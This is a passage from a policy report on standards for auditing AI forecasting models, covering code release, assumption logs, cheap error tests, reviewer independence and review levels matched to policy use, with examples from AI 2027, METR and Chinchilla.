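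There is also far less data to check AI forecasts against. Rice and colleagues could compare CovidSim with actual deaths within about three months, and the debt researchers had several decades of records from 20 countries. Data on AI time horizons go back only to 2019, and there is no earlier takeoff to compare a takeoff model with. AI forecasts also lack a simple check on the headline result, such as multiplying a death rate by a population. Kwa's simplified model comes closest, but it is not fully independent of the original.

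Virgin stood to lose a contract and could take its case to court. Few people have a comparable reason to challenge an AI forecast, though a developer whose model is close to a legal compute threshold might. Audits of AI forecasts also have to be faster. The AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecasts within three months in 2026, so a critique that took three years, as the critique of the debt paper did, would appear long after the forecasters had abandoned the model.

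## Standards for code release, documentation and adversarial review

No government, journal or forecasting group seems to have adopted rules for auditing AI forecasting models. The closest existing rules cover the UK government's own analysis, American banks' models and published research. They vary in strictness, but all provide for a check by someone who did not do the original work.

### Rules in force

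*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) applies to anyone who commissions, produces or checks analysis for the UK government. The current edition, published on 1 July 2025, replaced one from 2015. It divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may fill several roles on a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

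The book separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations that a department can decline if it explains why ("should"). It requires independent checking and user documentation, and recommends a log of assumptions. For each assumption, the log should give the reason for it, its reliability, its effect on the result, the date, and the names of the people who made it and signed it off. Publishing the code is optional, but departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, with exceptions for matters such as national security.

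Checking ranges from the analyst's own tests to an external audit, depending on how complex the analysis is and how much harm an error could do. New methods need more checking, and so does any analysis that a decision depends on heavily. If time runs out, the analysts should record what they did not check.

For 15 years, American bank regulators' standard text on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several related documents, including the handbook that bank examiners had used.

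The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge". People who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should tell users about the model's limits and restrict or closely monitor its use. Banks should also compare a model's output with actual outcomes, particularly when the model depends heavily on expert judgement.

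The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they may still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, so it would probably not cover Reinhart and Rogoff's averages or an estimate of training compute from the 6ND formula.

The main standard for research is the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which covers seven practices: registering a study, publishing its protocol, publishing its analysis plan, following a reporting checklist, and sharing materials, data and code. Each practice has three levels. For code, "disclosed" requires researchers only to state whether it is available, "shared and cited" requires them to put it in a trusted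 repository, and "certified" requires an independent party to confirm that they did so properly. A separate standard covers computational reproduction by an independent party.

| | Aqua Book | US bank guidance | TOP 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | People who produce or use UK government analysis | Mainly banks with assets above $30 billion | Researchers, where a journal, funder or other body adopts it |
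| Who checks | An assurer, always separate from the analyst | Experts with independence and standing | An independent party, at the strictest level |
| Records | Logs of assumptions, decisions and data, and of the checks | A list of models, with documentation | Up to seven kinds of research output |
| What determines the effort | Risk and complexity | How much depends on the model, and its purpose | The adopter's choice |
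| Force | Part required, part "comply or explain" | Advisory | None until somebody adopts it |

More than 5,000 journals and organisations signed up to the original 2015 TOP guidelines. Mellor (2026), in *Announcing a New Resource for Journals and Publishers*, points out that papers in journals with strong sharing policies have proved easier to reproduce, although such journals may also attract more careful authors. The 2025 version focuses on researchers and studies rather than journals, so a forecasting group could adopt it for its own work. The Center for Open Science, which maintains TOP, committed to adopting it for its own work (Mellor and Zaringhalam, 2025, *From Policy to Practice*).

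### The gap for AI forecasts

The Aqua Book and the bank guidance mention AI only as a tool that might produce an analysis, and the bank guidance leaves out generative AI. Neither specifically covers models that forecast AI's progress.

The Aqua Book would still apply if a UK department commissioned such a forecast, because the department is accountable for the quality of outside work it commissions. It would also apply if officials used a forecast from a website in their own analysis, since they would be reusing someone else's model for a new purpose. But if a minister only reads the forecast and is persuaded by it, nobody has to check it, because the minister hasn't commissioned anything. Judging by the known cases, AI forecasts mostly reach politicians this way.

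Two narrower texts cover some of the inputs. The European Commission's guidelines include methods for estimating training compute and a 30% accuracy requirement, but they apply to a company's estimate for its own model. Li and colleagues' checklist for scaling-law papers is only a proposal and has no section for a forecaster's judgements about the future. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting makes a broader call for independent replication and red teams, but it does not specify who should do the work or what they should receive.

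### What forecasters release now

METR has the most complete release of the three main groups. It publishes its analysis code, the results of AI attempts, and a dated list of updates. When it changed its test suite in January 2026, it put the data for both versions in the same repository and showed the old and new estimates side by side, so anyone can tell a change in the AIs from a change in the test.

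| | METR | Epoch AI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Public for the time-horizon analysis | Public for the Chinchilla refit; an interactive version of GATE | Public for AI 2027; an interactive version of the newer model |
| Data | Results of attempts, but few tasks and no individual human times | Public database of AI models | Inputs and ranges in the write-ups |
| Version history | Dated list of updates, with two versions online | Dated changelog for the database's documentation | Dated posts and notes in the write-ups |
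| Corrections | A line in the list, with a separate technical note | Revisions to the documentation and papers | Posts that explain each change, and payments to critics |

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records changes to definitions and formulas. In June 2024, for example, Epoch AI redefined its confidence ratings in terms of 90% intervals, and in May 2025 it clarified which models count as "frontier". Users also need to know when the estimate for a model changes, because a 10% revision can move the model across a legal threshold.

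The AI Futures Project explains its changes of mind unusually well, but the explanations are scattered. Between December 31, 2025 and mid-August 2026, it published five posts that introduced, clarified, graded or updated its timelines forecasts. A reader who wants to know which forecast was current in March 2026 has to piece it together from those posts.

None of the three seems to have a written corrections policy. METR's publication policy is to release a time horizon once the AI is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind, but the policy does not cover estimates that turn out to be wrong. The March 3, 2026 entry in METR's list reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". Readers have to find a separate note to learn that some horizons fell by as much as 20%.

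### A release package

Most of what an auditor needs already exists on the forecaster's computer when the forecast comes out, so the main job is to organize it.

**Runnable code with fixed versions.** *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (2026) defines the minimum as the data, the complete code and a full specification of the software environment. A simulation should also include its random seed, so that a second run draws the same numbers. Its starting date should be explicit too; the AI 2027 code seems to have taken its date from the computer's clock.

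A code release should include the expected output and how far a correct rerun may differ from it. Suppose an event occurs in 30% of a model's 5,000 runs. The standard error of that estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 5,000), or about 0.65 percentage points. Two correct sets of 5,000 runs with different seeds should agree to within about 1.8 points 95% of the time. A gap of five points would mean something other than the seed had changed.

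Documentation should state each assumption as an equation. A sentence such as "each doubling gets 10% easier" can be coded in several ways, and the worst AI 2027 bug came from that kind of vagueness. The documentation should also include a single run worked through with central values, showing the intermediate results, so that readers can check the logic with a calculator before opening the code.

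Each input should have a source and a label. "Measured" would mean that somebody observed the value, "fitted" that it came from a curve, and "judged" that the forecaster chose it. If a forecaster picks a value between two fitted ones, that value counts as judged. An auditor can use the label to decide whether to check the measurement, refit the curve, or try other values.

Part of an assumptions log for the April 2025 AI 2027 model, with Lifland's values, might have looked like this. The last two columns give the change in the time until a superhuman coder arrives, before accounting for any speed-up from AI research.

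| Input | Label and source | Alternative | Exponential run | Superexponential run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon of 15 minutes | Fitted, by METR | 7.5 minutes | +5 months | +1 month |
| Doubling time of 4.5 months | Judged, after fits of 7 and 3.5 months | 7 months | +41 months | +21 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | Judged | 5% shorter | No effect | +14 months |
| Required horizon of 10 years | Judged | 1.5 months (Jurkovic's value) | −28 months | −8 months |

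The only value here taken directly from data has the least effect. A policymaker could learn that from four lines of a table, but titotal had to work through the code to show how much depended on judgement.

The source should specify the release a figure came from. The 15-minute figure dates from before METR removed its penalty on steep curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty generally lowered 80% horizons, so the figure was probably a little too short. A forecaster who had recorded the release would know to update the figure.

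A **map from text to code** matches every result, chart and described step to the lines that produce it. It should work in both directions, so that it also reveals steps that are in the code but missing from the text. AI 2027 would have had no code to list for its benchmark curve or its best-known chart.

Modelers should keep a **dated change log** that gives the old result, the new result and the reason for each change, and that separates bug fixes from new data and changed opinions. Lifland's breakdown of the AI 2027 corrections, which gives the effect of each change in months, is a good example. Without such a breakdown, critics can mistake a changed opinion for an admission of error, and modelers can present a bug fix as new evidence.

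### Cheap tests for known errors

Tests that take minutes or hours would have revealed nearly all the coding and fitting errors that outsiders found in AI forecasting models.

| Error | Test | What the test would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 interpolated the wrong quantity | Run the progress multiplier backwards | A value of 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools had slowed research |
| Superexponential runs in AI 2027 hardly depended on the starting horizon | Enter an absurd value, such as 15 nanoseconds | The forecast still peaks in mid-2026 |
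| AI 2027 did not use its benchmark curve | Look up the curve in the map from text to code | No matching code |
| The AI 2027 chart applied its 15% gain to the wrong quantity | Measure each doubling time on the plotted curve | Doublings that do not shorten by 15% |
| The Chinchilla optimiser stopped early | Start it from several points and compare where it ends | Different coefficients each time |
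| The Chinchilla intervals were too narrow | Refit to a random half of the data | Intervals that do not widen by about 40% |
| DeepMind rounded the Chinchilla coefficients too far | Predict the losses from the printed formula | Predictions that are consistently too high |
| METR penalised steep curves | Fit again without the penalty | Shorter 50% horizons for the strongest AIs |

Halving the data should widen an interval by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, or about 40%. If removing half the data leaves the interval unchanged, the interval cannot be measuring the uncertainty in the data.

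An auditor can test a curve fit by multiplying the whole error measure by 100. The fitted coefficients should not change, because the best curve through a set of points should not depend on the units of error. This test would probably have caught both the METR error and the early stopping in Chinchilla.

In METR's program, multiplying every task's weight by 100 would have made the penalty on steep curves 100 times weaker relative to the data, which would have steepened the curve and changed the horizons. In DeepMind's program, multiplying the error by 400 would have undone the mistaken averaging over about 400 points, and the optimiser would have continued towards a better fit. An auditor who knew nothing about AI could have run either test by changing one number.

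The next error will probably differ in kind from those already found, so the useful tests are general ones that an auditor can run on any model without suspecting a particular error. These are a backcast, an extreme value for every input, a change of scale, and a refit to half the data. When testing extreme values, the auditor has to change linked inputs together, such as the starting horizon and the doubling time.

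### Who should do the reviewing

Even a complete package is useful only if someone examines it, and AI 2027 shows how easily reviewers can fail to do so. Dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, commented on drafts of the scenario before publication. The team sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but says almost nobody looked at it. The team also asked several professional forecasters to review the timelines work, mainly by estimating the inputs. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found.

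These readers were qualified and willing to work, but they had an exciting story to read and nobody had asked them to check the equations. An invitation to review a model should name the task, for example "run the code and try to break the interpolation", and the authors should publish a list of who checked what.

| Form of review | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited readers | Drafts of AI 2027 | Quick, and comes before publication | Readers choose the interesting parts, and the authors choose the readers |
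| Bounty | $500 each to titotal and Johnson | Open to strangers with no reason to be polite | Pays only for errors, so a clean result goes unreported |
| Commissioned auditor | METR's assessment of research at Anthropic | Time and access to private material | The client may control what comes out |
| Rival team | Kwa's eight-parameter model | Tests the structure as well as the code | May share the original's inputs, and does not check its code |

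Bounties have given the best value so far, since the AI Futures Project paid only $1,000 for everything its two critics found. But the critics cannot have been motivated mainly by money. Teams that checked economics papers took 13 days on average. At eight hours a day, a critic who spent that long on a forecasting model would earn about $5 an hour from a $500 bounty. Bounties therefore depend on people who are annoyed or curious enough to work for almost nothing, and these people will choose models for their fame rather than their importance.

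A model that matters to policy therefore needs a paid reviewer. The fee should be the same whether or not the reviewer finds errors, though the client can add a bonus for serious ones. The money should preferably come from a third party, such as a grantmaker or the government body that intends to use the forecast, because a reviewer who hopes for repeat business from the forecaster has a reason to be lenient.

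Independence is a matter of degree. Barry works with METR, but this did not stop him from publishing many alternatives that gave lower figures than METR's official one. Kwa works at METR, and the AI Futures Project model he rebuilt relies on METR's time horizons, so he is independent of the project but not of its main data source. Reviewers should disclose such links, and a high-stakes model should have at least one reviewer with none.

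The bank guidance also asks banks to consider the combined risk from models that share assumptions or data. AI forecasters often take their compute figures from Epoch AI and their ability measurements from METR. If one of those figures is wrong, several forecasts may agree and all be wrong in the same direction. A funder with money for only a few audits should probably start with the shared inputs.

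A reviewer needs all the files the authors used, including unpublished ones. Access must also come with a right to publish. In METR's work at Anthropic, the company's redactions leave outsiders to take the conclusion largely on trust. A company may have good reasons to hide trade secrets, but a forecasting group that writes for the public has far fewer reasons for secrecy. The group should be able to correct facts in a draft of the review but not block its publication.

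Reviewers should give authors some notice before publishing a critique. Lifland got notice from titotal, but Rogoff got none from his critics. Two weeks would be enough for most forecasting models.

The hardest condition to meet is giving reviewers the authority to require changes. A reviewer inside a bank may be able to get a model changed or withdrawn, but titotal, reviewing AI 2027 from outside, could only publish criticisms and hope for a response. The forecasters did reply, first in a comment and then at length about six months later. A duty to reply would make up for part of this lack of authority. The forecasters would have, say, a month to mark each criticism as accepted, rejected with a reason, or still open, and to link to the list from the forecast itself. A government that uses the model could enforce this by declining to cite it until the reply appears.

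### Matching the review to the use

Full treatment for every number would be a waste. The same model can be harmless in an essay and dangerous in a statute, so the level of review should follow from the use. One possible scale has four levels:

| Use | What the forecaster releases | Who reviews it | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate cited as background | Source, date, range and a label (measured, fitted or judged) | Somebody other than the writer compares it with the source | Under an hour |
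| A published forecast | The full release package | An outsider reruns the code and applies the general tests | About a day |
| A model behind a policy recommendation | The same, with a sensitivity test and all adjustments made by judgement | A paid reviewer with the right to publish, and a written reply | Two or three weeks |
| A model that sets a legal line | The same, with any private data open to reviewers | Reviewers whom the government appoints, and a rival team that builds its own model | Months, before the rule takes effect |

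The effort figures are guesses, based on how long a CODECHECK and the economics teams' reviews took. A rival model that a legislature could rely on would take much longer than the 15 hours Kwa spent on his.

Lifland's estimates of what a waiting period would achieve belong at the policy recommendation level, because he used them to argue for a longer waiting period. If Congress chose 60 or 90 days because of those estimates, the model would move up a level. Forecasters can reach that higher level with little warning. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to a post by AI Futures Project, and a senator could ask for a number at any such hearing.

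The government should take over responsibility for the review at the highest level, because a small nonprofit cannot be expected to pay for an audit each time a legislator takes an interest in its work. The UK already has people who could do part of the work. The Government Actuary's Department reviews models for the whole public sector, and the tax authority has a small team that independently checks a sample of its most important models. These reviewers could find a bad interpolation without help, but they would need specialists for questions such as whether time horizons will keep growing exponentially.

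A forecast used to set a legal threshold should also have an expiry date. The Aqua Book calls this a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis without reviewing it again. Six months would be reasonable for AI at present. A large surprise, such as the speed-up that upset the AI Futures Project's forecasts in November 2026, should bring the date forward.

The 2015 version of TOP had numbered levels, and many readers assumed the highest was best for every study. A separate scheme then added up journals' levels into a single score, which Grant and colleagues describe as simplistic, and later research cast doubt on the scores' reliability. To avoid similar problems, a scale for AI forecasts should grade how a forecast is used rather than the forecaster. For example, a rough model that is honestly labelled would be acceptable as background for an essay.

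### Objections

Small groups may not have the resources for any of this. The AI 2027 team estimated that it put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario. But much of the package takes little extra work if groups build it as they go, and AI agents can now do most of the rerunning. The expensive reviews apply only when a government wants to act on a model, and a few weeks of a specialist's time costs far less than the £40 million that Britain expected to pay for its rail mistake.

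Delay is a more serious worry. Lifland estimated the effect of Anthropic's training pause one day after the company announced it, and far fewer people would have been interested a month later. But reviewers can do most of the checking in advance. Once outsiders have reviewed a model, its authors can run it with new inputs the same afternoon, and a reviewer needs to check only the changes. For a new model, the bank rule on urgent use is sensible. The model's authors should publish it with a prominent notice that nobody independent has checked it, and nobody should base an irreversible decision on it. The AI 2027 forecast could have carried such a notice from its first day.

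Publishing a test's tasks can also make its results less reliable, which is why METR keeps most of its tasks private, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of one to four hours, where the best AIs of 2025 were, and that the topics of all 14 were public. A developer who trained heavily on those topics could raise its score without improving much elsewhere. A commenter fairly replied that six years of results and similar trends in other tests support the long-run trend, though they give less support to the latest result.

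Auditors need only a few trusted people to see some of METR's 194 private tasks, so the tasks can stay private. If a tenth of them had a serious fault, an inspector who examined 30 at random would find at least one faulty task about 96% of the time. The inspector could sign a confidentiality agreement that covers the tasks but not the number of faults. METR could also publish tasks as it retires them, which would let outsiders check old scores without exposing the tasks still in use.

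An audit can make a bad model more persuasive. The best protection is to replace the word "audited" with a description of what the auditor did, such as "an outsider reran the code and got the same median". Readers are unlikely to mistake that for a claim that the forecast date is right.

Reviewers can also estimate how many errors they have missed, which is more informative than a certificate. Britain's energy department trains staff on a model that it has sabotaged, and a similar method can measure how thorough a review is. Suppose somebody secretly plants ten errors in a copy of a forecasting model, and a reviewer finds seven of them along with seven real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about ten real errors, and three remain. But real errors are usually harder to find. In the SciCoQA tests, GPT-5 found 46% of real mismatches and 71% of planted ones.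 At that ratio, the reviewer would have caught only 45% of the real errors, and eight or nine would remain.

The strongest objection to strict standards is that they might stop people from publishing models at all. The AI 2027 team has said it would be a shame if people kept their predictions to themselves because they felt intimidated. A forecaster who releases code can expect public criticism of it, and so risks much more than one who simply announces a date on a podcast. Standards that applied only to published models would therefore reward vagueness.

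Policymakers should apply these standards to any number, whatever its origin. A chief executive's prediction would carry the label "judged", with no code, sources or record of past changes, and officials should give it less weight than a flawed model with a long list of corrections. TOP's mildest level is a good starting point for nervous authors, since it requires them only to state what they have and have not released. METR and the AI Futures Project both published corrections that weakened their own headline results, but forecasters will keep doing that only if it harms them less than staying silent. Journalists and critics can help by treating a prompt correction as a point in the author's favour.
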